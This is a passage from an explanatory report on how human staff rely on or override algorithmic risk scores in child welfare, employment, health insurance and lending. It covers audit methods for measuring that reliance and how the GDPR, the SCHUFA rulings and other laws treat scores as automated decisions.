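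De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county investigated only 66% of the calls that carried the label, even though it sounds like an order. Workers still took the tool into account. The county investigated 71% of the calls that would have received the label if the score had been calculated correctly, up from 58% of comparable calls before the tool was introduced. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, so the score mainly changed which families the county investigated.

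A technical fault then created an unplanned test by making the system read some records wrongly, often as zero, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. The county investigated 57% of the calls that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls labelled mandatory.

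Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the recalculated score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. After those investigations, the county opened cases more often for the families whose scores had been too low, which suggests that the workers were right to worry.

The workers could do this because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records, and had done the job before there was a score. They could judge the family on what they knew without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the fault but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

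The result is encouraging, but the county still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled families, and an investigation is a serious intrusion. New workers who have never done the job without a score may also be less able to notice when one looks wrong. The study found no sign that the tool made racial disparities worse. Once the tool was in use, the county investigated a slightly smaller share of calls about Black children and a slightly larger share of calls about white children.

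Polish employment offices formally gave their staff more freedom, but the staff hardly used it. From 2014 a computer used unemployed people's personal details and interview answers to sort them into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. Staff could change a person's profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons given were a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

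Most of the profiles might still have been right, but none of the reasons given is that staff had checked the profile and agreed with it. Much of the computer's data also came from the interview, so a clerk probably had less independent evidence than a call worker in Allegheny County. The rate would not include cases where a clerk changed an answer to get a different profile, as loan officers at the large European bank did with debts and incomes.

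Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out which data the offices could use. The government abolished the system in 2019.

### Pressure to stay close to a prediction

An employer can also formally allow staff to disagree with a score but evaluate them on how closely they follow it. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is accused of doing this with a tool called nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide and bases coverage decisions on the patient's plan and the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

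In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, down from 3%. The same month, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment too early, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

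The lawsuit also alleges that patients who appealed a refusal won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If both figures are right, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and more than 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. The patients who appeal may have the strongest cases, so the error rate for all refusals may be lower than 90%. The high reversal rate would still be a good reason for the company to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged.

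In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let stand those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

If the target was as strict as STAT reported, it would have left staff almost no room to disagree with the prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each employee's average, an employee could give one patient extra days only by ending another patient's care sooner than predicted.

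## Measuring how far the model decides

To measure how far a model decides, an auditor has to count outcomes and then work out what staff would have done without it. Suppose 10,000 applicants pass a lender's knockout rules. The software approves 6,000, refuses 2,500 and refers 1,500 to underwriters, who see a score and a recommendation on each file.

| Route | Applications | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
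| Automatic approval | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Automatic refusal | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Referred, model recommends approval | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Referred, model recommends refusal | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,660 | 3,340 |

### Four percentages from the same records

The lender could truthfully report that outcomes matched the model in 98.8% of applications, or in 92% of the files underwriters reviewed. It could also report that about 75% of refusals involved no human, or that staff reversed 2.6% of the model's refusals.

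The 98.8% agreement rate describes the whole process fairly, since only 120 outcomes differed from the model's. But we can learn very little from it about the underwriters, who had no part in 8,500 of the cases. If they had decided each of their files by tossing a coin, overall agreement would still have been about 92.5%.

The 92% agreement rate covers only the files on which staff could disagree. It combines two different rates, because underwriters reversed 10% of the recommended refusals and 5% of the recommended approvals. An override report would list the two rates separately.

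The 75% is 2,500 of the 3,340 refusals, and it probably matters most to applicants. Lenders such as Upstart and OppFi publish the equivalent figure for approvals, which here would be 90%. Neither percentage measures how carefully anyone read the remaining files.

The 2.6% is 90 reversals out of 3,400 refusals, but no applicant had a 2.6% chance of reversal. The 2,500 automatic refusals had no chance of being reversed, and the 900 recommended refusals had a one in ten chance.

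### What reviewers decide without the score

None of these figures shows whether underwriters agreed because of the score. To find out, the auditor can hide the score and recommendation on a random selection of referred files and compare the underwriters' decisions with what the model would have recommended. If they match 70% of the time, about 1,050 of the 1,500 decisions would have matched anyway, and showing the score accounts for the other 22 percentage points of agreement, or 330 files.

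Without the score, underwriters would have disagreed with the model on 450 files. They gave way on 330 of them, so their reliance on the model is

(agreement with score shown − agreement with score hidden) ÷ (1 − agreement with score hidden) = (0.92 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 73%.

The formula assumes that recommending a decision never deters an underwriter who would otherwise have made it. It is consistent with *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which defines reliance as the probability of following a recommendation, separate from the ability to tell good advice from bad. It is also consistent with *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which warns that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person's first decision already matched the advice.

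Reliance can be much lower. In the Dane County bail trial, blind agreement was also about 70%, but seeing the scores raised it by only 5.6 points. By the same formula, the judge followed the score over their own judgment in about 19% of disagreements. Ben-Michael and colleagues report a standard error of 2 points, so the true increase could be between about 2 and 10 points. Hiding the score on 200 of its 1,500 files would be enough for the lender to estimate the 22-point effect to within about 6.5 points either way.

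The auditor should also measure refusals and approvals separately. Suppose underwriters who can't see the score would refuse 585 of the 900 applicants the model recommends refusing. Showing them the score then adds 225 refusals to that group. These and the automatic refusals make up the 2,725 of 3,340 refusals, or 82%, that depended on the model.

A blind agreement rate of 70% doesn't prove that underwriters read the files well. The model recommends refusing 60% of the referred applicants, so an underwriter who refused 60% of them at random would agree with the model 52% of the time.

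Raji and Liu point out that hiding scores file by file can misjudge their effect. If people come to rely on a score because it is always there, hiding half the scores makes them rely less on the rest, and the test understates the score's normal effect. If frequent high-risk warnings make people less responsive, hiding half of them makes people respond more to the rest, and the test overstates the effect. In simulations based on the Dane County data, changing which judges saw the scores altered the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for some groups of defendants. Raji and Liu suggest randomising by reviewer as well, so that some people always see the score and others never do. A lender with only a few underwriters could swap the two groups after a month to reduce the effect of differences between individual underwriters.

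Another method is to have underwriters decide before they see the score, then let them change their decisions. The share of decisions they change is called the switch fraction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used a procedure like this. The method is convenient, but it may understate reliance in ordinary work, because people who have committed to an answer tend to keep it, as the loan committees at BancaMia did. Twenty of the 22 experiments studied lay people, so their results aren't suitable benchmarks for underwriters.

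### Whether reviewers follow the right recommendations

Giving way in 73% of disagreements is sensible if the model is usually right in those cases. Raees and Papangelis note that neither the agreement rate nor the switch fraction accounts for whether the model is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) does so with two rates, both based on cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. The hit rate is how often people adopt correct advice, and the false-alarm rate is how often they adopt wrong advice.

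Their data cover more than 41,000 human judgements in 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues summarise the ability to tell the two apart as

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

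where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The averages above give a *d*′ of about 0.4, and zero would mean no ability at all. These people mostly erred by ignoring good advice. An underwriter with rates of 90% and 80% would have about the same low *d*′, even though they followed most of the advice, right or wrong.

A lender rarely knows at the time whether a score is wrong, so the auditor has to add false scores deliberately. Suppose the auditor takes 100 old applications with strong evidence that the applicant could repay. Underwriters see 50 of them without a score and approve 40. They see the other 50 with a false score that recommends refusal, and approve 18. The false score therefore led to 22 more refusals, a difference of 44 percentage points, give or take 17. Without the comparison group, the auditor would have attributed all 32 refusals to the score, although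 underwriters would probably have refused about 10 of those applicants anyway.

The auditor should also plant false approvals, and make sure that no planted file leads to a real loan or refusal. The errors should be few and resemble the model's real mistakes. If staff notice many bad scores, they may start to distrust the good ones, which would change the behaviour the audit is meant to measure.

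Berger and colleagues also tested a process that makes blind comparisons routine. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. In all 10 datasets, this process was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The invented lender would need a second underwriter for about 450 of its 1,500 referred files.

### Jumps at the cut-off and review time

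An auditor can use existing records to estimate how much a model's recommendation affects decisions, without running an experiment. Suppose the model recommends approving applicants whose predicted chance of default is 10% or less and refusing the rest. Applicants at 9.9% and 10.1% are almost identical, so underwriters who judged them on their merits would approve them at nearly the same rate. If underwriters approve 90% of applicants just below the line and 25% of those just above it, the recommendation is changing the approval rate there by about 65 percentage points. At Virginia's sentencing cut-off, the equivalent jump was 6 points.

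The test applies only to people near the line, and it misses any influence that grows gradually with the score. Something else may also change at 10%, such as the interest rate or the documents that staff must collect. The auditor should also count the applications on each side of the line, because a pile-up just below it may mean that staff have been editing figures so that applications pass, as they did at the large European bank.

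Review time is a cruder measure, but it can show that a review didn't happen. Suppose it takes at least two minutes to open and read the bank statements, and underwriters confirmed 500 of the 810 recommended refusals in under one minute each. Adding those 500 to the 2,500 automatic refusals raises the share of refusals with no real review from 75% to about 90%. A long review time proves much less, since the underwriter may have left the file open while doing something else. A log of which documents the underwriter opened is better evidence.

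### Knowledge that would not change the decision

A low reversal rate can also be correct, even when underwriters have knowledge that the model lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) applied their test for such knowledge to 3,617 emergency patients with internal bleeding. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 on a standard risk score, which uses nine facts about each patient, would have been right more often than the doctors were (60% against 55%) and would have missed only slightly more serious cases.

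Alur and colleagues then took 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had known nothing beyond these facts, a swap should have improved the decisions about as often as it made them worse. The swaps made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2, so the doctors knew something that the simple rule left out, even though they were less accurate than the rule. A lender could run the same test only if it had repayment records for some of the applicants its staff would refuse.

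Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that extra knowledge is useful to a lender only if it can change the decision. They prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the model's choice after learning what the person knows. In the example of the $10,000 loan, where the break-even point is a 10% risk, the lender would approve an applicant at 8%. If a phone call will show that the true risk is either 4% or 12%, with equal probability, the call is worth $60, because at 12% the lender avoids an expected loss of $120 by refusing. If the call could only move the estimate to 7% or 9%, it would improve the prediction but be worth nothing, because the lender would approve the loan either way.

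One test of the idea used chest X-rays that five radiologists read for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When false alarms and missed findings counted as equally bad, radiologists who added more information also tended to improve decisions more. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed finding, the radiologists' information had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations, though their knowledge had not changed.

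An auditor should therefore expect few reversals for applicants far from the break-even point. Even modest new information should change some decisions near that point, so a reversal rate close to zero is more suspicious there.

### Overrides that an algorithm can predict

Staff who often override a score may not be judging each case afresh. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied 37,449 risk ratings of 4,414 business borrowers at a large American bank from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard produced a rating from 1 (safest) to 15, which a manager could change. Managers kept about 55% of the ratings and changed the rest, usually to a riskier grade.

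Harding and Vasconcelos then trained algorithms to predict the managers' final ratings. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted 95.9% of them exactly. A simpler model that added up weighted factors predicted 53.7%, slightly worse than copying the scorecard. The managers seem to have followed fairly consistent patterns that a simple points system couldn't capture. Their ratings also became more predictable, as the random forest's accuracy rose from 91.2% in 2010 to 96.4% in 2018. The scorecard may have improved, or managers may have come to rely on it more.

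If the result holds up, most of the bank's overrides followed from recorded facts, even though its override rate was 45%. The managers had real power over the scorecard, but the bank could have built much of what they did into a better one. Harding and Vasconcelos conclude that a fairly simple algorithm could do this task just as well.

That goes further than the evidence allows. Some of the recorded facts were human judgements, such as a grade for the quality of the borrower's management, but removing the staff-graded and categorical facts reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. A bigger concern is that the average firm appears more than eight times in the data, and the study doesn't report whether it kept each firm's ratings together when splitting the data for training and testing. If it didn't, some of the random forest's accuracy may have come from matching a firm to its earlier rating.

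The study also didn't examine whether the managers' changes predicted defaults, of which there were only 359. The algorithm's match with 96% of the managers' ratings doesn't show that those ratings were good, or that the other 4% were mistakes. The 4% may be cases where a manager knew something important. An auditor who repeats the exercise should test the algorithm on borrowers who weren't in its training data, then closely examine the decisions it fails to predict.

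### The 2026 American guidance on model risk

American bank regulators now base the oversight a model needs partly on how much the bank uses it. The OCC issued its guidance of April 17, 2026 jointly with the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, which published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance defines a model's exposure as the significance of its output to the bank's business decisions, and its purpose as the nature and importance of what the bank uses it for. Exposure and purpose together determine the model's materiality, and a more material model warrants more rigorous oversight. Complexity, weak data and doubtful assumptions add to the risk.

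The guidance suggests portfolio size as one measure of exposure. By that measure, a lender whose model automatically refuses 2,500 people has the same exposure as one with equal lending whose underwriters decide every file. Counting the outcomes that depend on the model would distinguish them. In the example, that count is the 8,500 automatic decisions plus the 330 in which underwriters deferred to the model, or 88% of all applications. Whether the law treats those decisions as automated is a separate question. The guidance also advises further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, so a lender that built a score to sort files and now uses it to refuse people should review it again.

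Banks don't have to follow any of this. The text says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were binding. The regulators expect the new text to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

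The guidance's definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it probably excludes many knockout rules. The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and expect banks to choose suitable controls. In April they promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

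For a lender whose software drafts loan memos, the guidance therefore covers a conventional scoring model but not the language model that writes the memo. Yet the memo may be what persuades the underwriter. An auditor can test this by hiding the memo on some files, the score on others, and both on the rest of the sample.

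## When the law treats the score as the decision

Most laws on automated decisions apply only when no person was meaningfully involved, so a lender might hope to avoid them by having an employee confirm every refusal. Laws differ on how much the employee must do for this to work. In the European Union, the score itself can count as the decision, before any employee has seen the file.

The laws are easier to compare when applied to one hypothetical lender. It buys its scores from an outside credit bureau, and 3,000 of its applicants a year fail the cut-off. Software generates a proposed refusal for each of them, and an employee either confirms it or approves the loan, which is a low-side override. Half the files go to a quick branch, where staff see only the score and the proposed refusal, need a manager's permission to approve, and spend about 20 seconds on each file. The other half go to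 a careful branch, where trained staff read the whole application and can approve it themselves. Each branch approves 15 of its 1,500 applicants, or 1%.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The text speaks of a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. An institution may make such a decision only if:

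- it is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

If an institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token human review doesn't stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, the quick branch's refusals are probably solely automated, while the careful branch's probably are not.

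### The SCHUFA judgment

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates scores that estimate how likely consumers are to meet future payments, and supplies them to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong.

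SCHUFA told OQ her score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which facts went into the calculation or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

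The Court considered whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was easy to meet, since software produced the score. The third depended on what lenders did with the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank "draws strongly" on it, and a poor score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. On those facts, the CJEU held that the score played a determining role in the granting of credit, so calculating it was already a decision under Article 22.

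Under this reasoning, a human reviewer has much less influence on the legal outcome. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, notes that a bank employee made the final refusal and that companies had believed such a step kept them outside Article 22. But the Court looked for automation in SCHUFA's calculation of the score, in which nobody at the bank took part. The employee's work matters only to the later question of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

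In the invented lender, both branches refuse 99% of the applicants with failing scores, which would probably count as "almost all cases". The bureau may therefore be making automated decisions even about people whose files the careful branch reads in full. That branch could reply that its staff would have refused most of these people anyway because of other facts in the file, and it could test this by hiding the score on some files. It is unclear whether a court would accept this reply. The Wiesbaden court made a finding about how often refusals followed poor scores, but it didn't separate refusals caused by the score from those that would have happened anyway.

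The Court's other reason was that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would have a right to an explanation but no one to get it from. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, because it would have made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score, because it generally doesn't know how a bureau calculates one.

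This argument is weaker for a lender that builds its own model, because the lender can explain both the score and the refusal. A careful review by its staff may still take the lender outside Article 22, although the Court's broad definition of a decision leaves some doubt.

A bureau whose score counts as a decision needs one of the three exceptions. The lawyer Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the bureau, not just the lender. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's law on scoring was enough, because it regulated how scores are used and not how they are calculated. The CJEU left that question to the German judges, but warned that SCHUFA would automatically be breaking the ban if it had no valid legal basis.

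### A disputed account of how banks use scores

The CJEU doesn't investigate facts in cases like this one, so it accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do. Its ruling depends on that description.

The credit industry disputes the SCHUFA judgment. CIPL's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024) comes from a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies. It points out that credit bureaus typically tell lenders in their contracts not to base a decision on the score alone, and that financial regulators hold the lender responsible for the outcome. In 2014, before the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had similarly held that a score only prepared a decision that a person then made. CIPL wants courts to confine the SCHUFA judgment to cases with the same facts.

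A contract is poor evidence of what a bank does in practice, however, and CIPL concedes that it is "not uncommon" for financial institutions to refuse a loan at first because of a low score alone. The judgment also applies only where a lender draws strongly on the score, so if the Wiesbaden court was wrong about how much some banks rely on it, the bureau's scores for those banks aren't decisions. The objection therefore limits how many scores the ruling covers, but doesn't undermine the test.

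CIPL suggests that a lender can distinguish itself from the bank in the case by giving the score only moderate weight, employing reviewers who know enough to overturn a recommendation, or buying scores from several bureaus so that none is decisive. But buying several scores may only move the automated decision from the bureau to the lender. If the invented lender bought three scores and automatically refused anyone whose average was too low, its own software would determine the refusal, and Article 22 would apply to the lender.

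Genicot welcomes the ruling but sees a practical difficulty. The same score could count as a decision when one bank buys it and as only information when another does. A bureau has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score. He suggests treating every bureau score as a decision. He also points to American law, which requires bureaus to disclose a consumer's score and the key factors that lowered it, regardless of how the score is used.

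### The explanation that Dun & Bradstreet owed

If a score is an automated decision, the person scored can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what this phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. When she asked for an explanation, the bureau said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The information it disclosed, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

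An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau hadn't explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged that, a second court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau should hand over. The expert said CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

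The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result, because otherwise she couldn't sensibly contest the decision. The bureau must explain this even if the process is complex. The Court also held that the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, since most people can't follow either.

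For a score like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A bureau could tell an applicant, for example, "With debts of €9,000 instead of €13,000, you would have passed." This is more useful than a formula, but it leaves the bureau a lot of choice about which change to mention. When a model has thousands of variables, many different changes would usually produce a pass, and some of them, such as being ten years older, are no help to the applicant. A bureau should choose changes that the applicant could check or make, and should not leave out the fact that lowered the score most.

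CK's case also shows why the explanation must concern the score the phone company used. If the phone company received a poor assessment while CK received a good one, an accurate explanation of the good one doesn't help her. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

A bureau can't refuse to answer just because the answer contains trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the bureau's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule.

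### German courts after the two judgments

The original case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which rejected the Hessian commissioner's view that SCHUFA had told OQ enough, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Unlike OQ, other applicants first had to prove that a lender had drawn strongly on their score, and the lender's reasons are usually in its own files.

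German courts disagreed about who should bear this burden. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (April 2025), a regional court judgment, applies a presumption in the applicant's favour. If a company pays for the bureau's scores, the court presumes that the score materially influenced its decision unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption has some logic, since companies rarely pay for information they ignore, but a lender could pay for a score and still treat it as one item among many.

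Two higher courts put the burden on the applicant that summer. In June, OLG Nürnberg (2025) held that the applicant must show that an unlawful automated decision took place, and that the bureau has no duty to supply missing facts. It also set a demanding standard for a "significant" effect. A court should consider whether the contract matters to how the person lives and whether they could get the same service elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms. In July, OLG München (2025) added that Article 22 doesn't protect people from the mere calculation of a probability, and that applicants must give concrete facts showing that a particular company based its decision about them wholly or materially on the score.

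Under that approach, an applicant the hypothetical lender refused would probably lose in court without the lender's records. The applicant's best evidence would be the 1% override rate, which only the lender knows.

On October 21, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on four similar claims against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them, in which a man had received a table of every score about him that SCHUFA had sent to its customers over 12 months. Each entry included a probability of payment and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probabilities that SCHUFA reported to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and nothing in the letter explained why. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more.

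The Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden rulings, at least in part, and sent the cases back for a new hearing. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything further for the time being. But the court made the applicants' task easier. According to Pfitzer, applicants need only show that the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score, and any explanation SCHUFA owes must be understandable. So if the bureau sent a score to the invented lender on Monday and the refusal arrived on Tuesday, the applicant would no longer need the lender's internal records to get started.

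Lawyers have read the ruling in opposite ways. Pfitzer thinks it considerably eases the burden of proof, while Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, sees more clarity but also higher hurdles. Both can be right, because someone who has been refused can now prove their case more easily, but someone who hasn't may have no claim to the full explanation. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), calls this a dangerous direction. A person who wants to find a mistake in their score before applying for a mortgage also has a good reason to ask for an explanation.

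German legislation has moved more slowly. The government proposed new scoring rules in February 2024, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early. The finance site ad-hocnews (2026) reported that a new legal framework could arrive as early as November 2026, and that SCHUFA plans to replace its scoring model with a more transparent one by the end of 2028.

An Austrian order published by the privacy group noyb (2025) shows how regulators can divide responsibility between a credit bureau and a company that uses its scores. Ruling on a complaint against both, the order bars the use of the complainant's credit scores for automated decisions without consent and gives the bureau four weeks to provide a complete and understandable explanation. But it rejects a request for a separate ban on the other company's automated decision about an energy contract.

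### Human involvement under other laws

Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, it largely doesn't matter whether a person or an automated system made the decision. The directive applies from November 20, 2026 and covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for an explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Lenders therefore gain less than they used to by arranging their process to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

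The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It requires human oversight of these high-risk systems whether or not their output counts as a decision. The supplier has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The lender has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

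The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it was taken without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes scoring. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, has long told organisations that a person must weigh and interpret the output before applying it, and must have the discretion to change the result.

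When a score counts as the decision, British law is less strict than EU law. A lender no longer has to meet one of the three exceptions to make an automated decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Instead, it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition. Its rules took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part that covers it. Technology falls under the rules if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business can show human involvement only if the reviewer:

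- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- analyses the output along with any other relevant information; and
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

If the reviewer doesn't meet all three conditions, the business must give people notice, access to information about the decision and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out. Lending counts as a significant decision, but California's privacy law exempts personal information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, already covers. That probably includes most of what a bank collects for a personal loan. The definition is still a good checklist for a lender that doesn't have to follow it.

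The two branches of the invented lender have the same override rate, yet they come out differently under most of these laws.

| Law | Quick branch | Careful branch |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the lender's refusal | Probably an automated decision | Probably not |
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the bureau's score | Probably an automated decision | Arguably one too, since 99% of low scores lead to refusal |
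| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Applicant can demand a review | Applicant can demand a review |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Too little oversight | Probably enough, if staff have the right training |
| British law | No meaningful human involvement | Probably meaningful |
| California's rules, where they apply | Automated, because staff consider nothing but the score | Not automated |

The British and Californian definitions depend on what the reviewer did, so an override rate of 1% can't settle whether a decision counts as automated. The lender needs records of which documents staff opened, what they concluded and whether they could have approved the loan on their own authority. These records may not be enough under the SCHUFA test, because the Court considered how closely refusals followed scores. A lender in the EU that buys scores should therefore agree with its bureau in advance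 on who will explain a refusal, rather than assume that human review makes this unnecessary.

The quick branch in the table could also comply poorly, by approving some applicants more or less at random until its override rate reached 10%. Refusals would then follow low scores less closely, which might help the bureau under the SCHUFA test, but nobody would have considered the applicants any more carefully.

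### Reasons for a refusal that is part score and part judgement

American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model made the decision, so an override process affects only which reasons they give. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

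The official commentary on Regulation B matches the reasons to the stage at which the application failed:

- **Refused on the score.** The reasons must be factors that the model actually scored.
- **Passed the score, then refused by staff.** In this case, a high-side override, the reasons must be facts that staff reviewed, even if the model had also used them.
- **Fell in a referral band, then refused by staff.** The reasons must come from both the score and the staff's review.
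- **Failed a knockout rule.** The lender must disclose the specific fact that triggered the refusal, such as a past bankruptcy.

The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons in total is unlikely to help the applicant. Suppose someone applies for the $10,000 loan, gets a score in the referral band and mentions self-employment income. The underwriter can't confirm that income and refuses the loan. The lender might give "debts too high for income" and "too many recent credit inquiries" from the score, and "unable to verify self-employment income" from the review. If it left out the third reason, the applicant might spend a year paying off debts when a set of tax returns would have been enough.

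Under the commentary, Longhofer's distinction between a "no" and a "maybe" affects where the reasons for a refusal must come from. If the invented lender treats every failing score as a refusal that staff may reverse, the score caused the refusal, so the reasons come from the model. If it treats a failing score as a referral that staff must decide, the reasons must come from both the model and the staff's review. At the quick branch, though, staff review only the score, so they have no reasons of their own to add. At the careful branch, an employee may have found a problem that the model missed, and a notice based only on the model would omit it.

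Rejected explanations are harder to handle. Suppose an applicant sends hospital letters to explain some late payments, and the employee reads them but decides they don't explain enough. The notice will probably list the late payments, so the applicant can't tell whether anyone read the letters. Regulation B doesn't clearly require the lender to mention the letters, but one sentence about them would help the applicant decide whether to send better evidence or give up.

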